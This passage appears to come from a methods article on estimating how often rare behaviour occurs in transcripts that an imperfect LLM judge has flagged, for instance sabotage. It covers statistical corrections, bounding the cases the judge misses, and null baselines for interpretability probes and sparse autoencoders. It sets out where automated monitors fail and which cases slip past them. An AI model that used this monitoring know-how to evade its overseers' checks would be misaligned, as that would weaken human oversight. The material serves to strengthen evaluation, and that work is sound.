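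A refined version that Chen and colleagues also analyse reduces the judge's influence when its errors are large:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on all transcripts − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the sabotage example, the best value is about 0.47. This lowers the standard error to 0.076 percentage points, which is still too large to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero.

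Sampling suspicious transcripts more often helps, as long as inverse-probability weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues choose each item with a probability that depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score from another model. A small constant in the formula gives even the least suspicious item some chance of selection. A judge model then labels the chosen items, and the risk score is never used as a label. Pinterest has measured rates this way every day for over a year.

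One rule of thumb is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If the judge makes more errors on risky or widely seen items, checking it on examples chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates. Drawing those examples with the same probabilities as the main sample avoids this problem.

### Where the corrections fail

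Lee and colleagues argue that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the human-labelled data differ from the data being measured, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not. Whether this is true depends on how the two datasets differ. Suppose 10% of the logs are true cases, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate flags 18% of them. If half the researcher's labelled set are true cases, the judge's misses and false positives there are equal in number, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and returns 18%. Rogan–Gladen returns the correct 10%, because it corrects the 18% using only the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, which don't depend on how common the behaviour is.

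Now suppose she measured the 90% sensitivity on blatant cases, but the cases in the logs are mostly subtle, and the judge catches only 45% of them. It flags 13.5% of the logs, and Rogan–Gladen gives 4.4%, less than half the true rate of 10%. Prediction-powered inference with a random sample from the same logs gives 10% on average, because the sample contains the same subtle cases. A random sample is the better choice when the behaviour is common enough to appear in it. Collecting known cases and using Rogan–Gladen suits rarer behaviour, if the collected cases are as hard to spot as those in the logs.

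The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails when the judge is barely better than guessing, because it divides by the difference between r and f. If the judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, the correction multiplies any error in the flag rate by five. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used the same formula in a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes in language models, and included the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. It estimated that 52% of Grok 4.1 Fast's open-ended answers to survey questions were authoritarian, with an interval from 34% to 100%. Leaving out the uncertainty in the judge's error rates would make such a result look much more precise than it is.

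No correction can recover a rate from a judge that never flags anything. If p is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that the judge flagged nothing in their batch of 100 conversations, which had 23 confirmed defects. Only labels from another source could have revealed those defects.

A judge can also get the overall rate right while mislabelling many individual items. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) used a small language model called Zephyr to label hate speech in 500 tweets. Zephyr labelled 43.0% of them as hateful, which matched the true rate only because its errors happened to cancel. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, it would label about 26% of tweets as hateful in a collection where only 5% were. Checking only the total would have missed these errors, so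 researchers should report both error rates, along with the judge's model and prompt.

### Auditing the discarded transcripts

Reading only the flagged transcripts shows how many flags are false, but it reveals nothing about the cases that the judge missed. For that, someone has to read a random sample of the discarded ones. If a share x of them are true cases, the chance that 300 randomly chosen transcripts contain none is

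(1 − x)³⁰⁰

If 1% of transcripts contain a case, the chance of finding none in 300 is 4.9%. Finding none in 300 therefore gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate, at the usual 95% confidence. For n transcripts with no cases, the limit is about 3/n. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule for sensitivity. Their quality check caught none of 23 confirmed defects, so its sensitivity could still be as high as 13%.

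A limit of 1% can be large compared with what the filter found. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 50,000 transcripts and readers confirm 250 of them, a rate of 0.5%. The readers also check 300 of the 49,500 discarded transcripts and find nothing. The discarded transcripts could still contain about 495 missed cases, which would make the true rate 1.5% and the judge's sensitivity only 34%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require reading 3,000 discarded transcripts, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes each.

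If the 300 contain one case, the best estimate is that the judge missed about 165, and the upper limit rises to about 780. The researcher should choose the sample size beforehand, because anyone who stops reading after a long enough run of harmless transcripts will set the limit too low.

Missed cases are most likely just below the judge's threshold, but reading mostly transcripts from that range weakens the limit on the rate of missed cases everywhere else. If 200 of the 300 transcripts come from just below the threshold and the other 100 from the rest, finding no missed cases in those 100 still allows a rate of 3% among the rest.

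The limit also assumes that the readers recognise every case. To check this, a colleague can mix 20 known cases into the sample without telling the readers, as physicists do with false signals. If the readers find 16, their sensitivity is about 80%, and the limit from 300 transcripts rises from 1% to about 1.25%. The known cases should include subtle ones, because readers who catch every obvious case may still miss the kind the judge missed.

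## How to filter activation data

Researchers can check a judge's flag by reading the transcript, but they can't read an activation, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To interpret it, they need a direction that they believe represents a concept, and filtering by that direction can easily seem to confirm their belief.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To find a direction for falsehood, the researcher records activations from statements she knows to be true or false. She then fits a weight for each dimension so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The weights, scaled to form a vector of length 1, give the direction v. An activation's projection on v is its weighted sum using the scaled weights.

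A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few directions out of a very large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction and each z, called a latent, is the strength of that direction in x. Nearly all latents are zero for any one activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a layer with 2,304 dimensions, and in their main comparison about 160 latents were active at a time. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept, and they usually identify the concept by reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly.

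### What limits the resolution

The projection on v varies between texts for reasons unrelated to the concept. The standard deviation of this variation corresponds to σ for the balance. If falsehood shifts the projection by half a standard deviation, even the best threshold classifies only about 60% of single activations correctly. The average projections for 100 true and 100 false statements would still differ by about 3.5 standard errors, provided the statements are independent.

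An SAE adds reconstruction error. The trained SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison explained about 85% of the variance in the activations, so a concept responsible for 1% of the variance could be lost entirely in the other 15%. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

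SAEs also have a built-in threshold. A TopK SAE, such as the one in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), keeps only the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent. Suppose the background variation has a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is 3 and a concept adds 1 to the projection. The latent is then zero for 97.7% of the activations that contain the concept. When it is active, it averages 3.37 with the concept and 3.28 without it. As on the balance, the share of activations that pass the threshold is much more informative than this average, since the concept makes the latent active 17 times as often.

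### Why the average points back at the filter

Suppose the researcher keeps the activations whose projection on v exceeds T and averages them to see what they have in common. If the activations are only noise, she can calculate their average in advance, as she could for the balance.

Let x be an activation with the overall average already subtracted. The covariance matrix Σ lists how each pair of dimensions varies together. The projection v·x then has the variance

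s² = vᵀΣv

and the vector Σv contains the covariance of each dimension with the projection. Any activation is the sum of a part that follows the projection and a remainder:

x = (v·x) × Σv/s² + remainder

Dividing it this way makes the remainder uncorrelated with the projection. For normal noise, that also makes the two independent. As with the patches of noise, the remainder therefore averages zero among the activations that pass, and the projection averages sλ(T/s). The average surviving activation is

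λ(T/s) × Σv/s

The bias from filtering points along Σv, regardless of what v was meant to represent. If all dimensions vary equally and independently, Σv points along v. Balanov and colleagues proved this case for noise images and a single template.

For example, take 1,000 independent dimensions with unit variance and a threshold of 3. Only 0.135% of activations pass, so the researcher needs about 741,000 tokens to get 1,000 survivors. Their average has a component of λ(3) = 3.28 along v. In each of the other 999 directions it has a random error of about 1/√1,000, and together these errors have a length of about 1. The cosine between the average and v is then

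3.28 / √(3.28² + 1) ≈ 0.96

She would get the same cosine of 0.96 if v came from a random number generator, so finding v again is no evidence that v represents falsehood or anything else. The 0.96 looks like strong confirmation because two unrelated directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which causes a different error. Suppose one direction u has a variance of 100, all the others have a variance of 1, and v has a cosine of 0.1 with u. With enough data, the average has a cosine of 0.995 with u and only 0.20 with v. If the researcher repeats the analysis with a direction for sarcasm that also has a cosine of 0.1 with u, the two averages will have a cosine of 0.99 with each other. She might conclude that the network represents falsehood and sarcasm in the same way, although the two original directions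 were almost perpendicular. Multiplying each average by the inverse of Σ removes this distortion, but it only returns the direction she put in.

### Reading the strongest examples

Researchers apply the same filter when they interpret a neuron or a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied a layer of 768 neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and read the ten that most strongly activated each neuron they studied.

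For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a collection drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the collection.

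Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons and in 14% of 29 random sets. They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, so the difference between neurons and random sets doesn't by itself show that the neurons were meaningful. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

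These patterns partly reflect how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region, so different kinds of sentences appear there in each collection. A few unusual sentences come up repeatedly. In the Quora collection, the most outlying 1% of sentences supplied 48% of the top examples, although the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

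### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for an equivalent check in AI, running the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism to see whether the analysis still finds it.

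Its simplest demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. At every layer, the analysis averages the activations over each sentence, finds the directions in which these averages vary most, and tests each direction for a correlation with the label. Some of the correlations pass the usual 5% test. This is expected, since about 50 in a thousand such tests would pass on pure noise. According to the paper, a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them.

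A probe on the same random network also predicted the labels of new sentences better than chance, and no correction for multiple tests would remove that result. A random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time, so a review that contains "awful" produces different activations from one that doesn't. The probe can use this difference because the random layers pass on information that is already in the text.

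A larger test compares the trained network with 100 random ones. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

(1 + k) / 101

With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% level, this means at each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one. For part-of-speech labelling with 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

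In the third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed the places' names. This time the random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. Most of the geographic information was therefore in the word vectors, but the trained layers added some.

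The film-review result is too weak to show that BERT doesn't represent sentiment. Each probe had 768 weights and only 900 training sentences, so it was probably noisy. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained an SAE on 100 million tokens at each of several layers. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training, the second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third matched the second but kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every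 token, so no word had a consistent representation.

They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent from its strongest examples, then used the description to judge which words in other examples activated it. The latent's score was based on these judgments, so it includes the language model's errors. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control's scores were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low.

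The latents from random networks mostly responded to one token each. One was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. The language model said it responded to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, which is unrelated to the token. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that the average score did not show.

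A random network can produce interpretable latents because text is already sparse, in the sense that any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same sparse z with new directions, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

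The result does not hold for every network. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which similar scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. In another study, on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their "frozen decoder" fixes the directions d at random values. Their "frozen encoder" fixes at random the weights that determine which activations switch each latent on. Their "soft-frozen decoder" lets the directions learn, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For one design of SAE, on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

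| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for accuracy of descriptions, and the trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they say that their random baselines "match" trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every score. Across three layers and two models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing facts.

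The soft-frozen version is also not fully random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. The frozen decoder is therefore a cleaner baseline, and it scores much lower on editing.

It does score almost as well as the trained SAE at predicting concepts. The test selects the most predictive of 73,728 latents, so even random directions can do fairly well. Suppose examples with and without a concept differ by 10 standard deviations along the right direction. Along a typical random direction, they differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, but along the best of 73,728 they differ by about 0.9, enough to classify 67% of examples correctly. Testing on new examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because the best random direction does carry some information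 about the concept.

Small differences between these scores may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and found that two single runs of the one-latent prediction test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. On two other common benchmarks, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained, so those benchmarks can't show whether a trained SAE is better than a random one.

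Noise also affects the choice between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. On many scores, a different variant did best with each seed. Someone who trains each variant once and keeps the best one is therefore often choosing it because its seed was lucky.

### Choosing the comparison

Different null data answer different questions:

| Null data | What stays real | What it means if the result is the same |
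|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations | The probe fitted chance differences |
| Random directions in the trained network | The activations | The result doesn't depend on v |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | The word vectors | The result doesn't need trained layers |
| All weights random | The text | The result doesn't need training |

Random directions should have realistic variance. Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their frozen directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. This raised the variance explained by the frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57, so using only directions drawn without matching the covariance would have made the trained SAE look better by comparison.

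These tests don't have to take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 null runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and that shuffling labels or randomly rotating the activations doesn't require retraining the network.

### Using the whole range of activations

A researcher can also avoid the filter by looking at weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and counted how often each common word occurred in each group. By chance, the counts would rise from each group to the next, or fall from each group to the next, 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, they did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs.

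Only 1.9% of the pairs had a steady trend in all four collections, but in more than four fifths of these, the trend went the same way every time. Unrelated trends would agree in only one case in eight. This is good evidence that some directions in BERT keep their meaning from one collection to another, which the top ten sentences could not have shown.

### Selecting on one prompt set and measuring on another

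If a researcher uses the same prompts to find a direction and to measure its effect, noise can produce a large apparent effect. Suppose her prompts are 100 true and 100 false statements, the activations have 1,000 independent dimensions with unit variance, and falsehood has no effect on them. She takes the difference between the two group averages as her direction. Along that direction, the two groups are about 4.5 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies about 99% of the statements correctly. On 200 new statements, the expected difference between the groups along that direction is zero.

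The new prompts should also differ in wording and subject. If all her false statements are about cities and all her true ones are about animals, a probe can learn the topic and still do well on new statements of the same kind. She shouldn't apply the same filter on v to both sets, because that would make them agree even on noise, as happened with the two halves of the micrographs.

### Changing the activations

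Recorded activations can show that a direction v carries information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add v to the activations, or remove their component along v, and see how the output changes.

Interventions also need a random baseline. In the intervention behind the fact-editing score, researchers transfer some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The frozen decoder scored 0.55 on this test with random directions, so a score is evidence for the learned directions only if it is well above 0.55. When the intervention is to add v, the effect should be compared with that of adding a random direction of the same length and similar variance. The variance matters because a filtered average that points mostly along a high-variance direction like u may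 change the output a great deal, whatever v represents.

An intervention that changes nothing can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a minimal network in which two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching A off has no effect because B still works, so a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use A. But switching A on while the input is off turns the output on. Large networks often have this kind of redundancy.

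### Trained networks are not noise

Every activation that passes the filter has a projection on v above T, so the average of those activations does too, whatever the data. The average's component along v is therefore never evidence of the predicted signal. The formula with Σv is more open to the objection that a trained network's activations are not noise, because it assumes a normal distribution and real activations form clusters.

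If the researcher subtracts the average that the formula predicts, and the same remainder appears with new prompts, the activations have structure that normally distributed noise lacks. That structure could still be a cluster of similar sentences, like the clusters found in BERT, with no connection to falsehood.

A stronger version of the objection is that randomising the weights removes the concept but also changes the covariance of the activations and erases everything else the network learned. When the experimenter weighed unheated samples, she removed the signal without changing the balance. Shuffled labels and random directions keep the real activations, but the concept may still be in them.

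A comparison with random networks can show whether a result depends on training. If random networks score just as well, the score is not evidence of a learned concept, though the concept may still be there. Heap and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. In the part-of-speech test, the layers that did no better than the random networks still contained part-of-speech information, much of it already in the word vectors.

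If the trained network scores higher, training made a difference, but the network may have learned something other than the proposed concept. A direction that separates true from false statements better in a trained network might represent how common a statement is, since false statements are rarer in the training text. Null data can't rule that out, so the researcher needs to test the direction on common false statements and obscure true ones.
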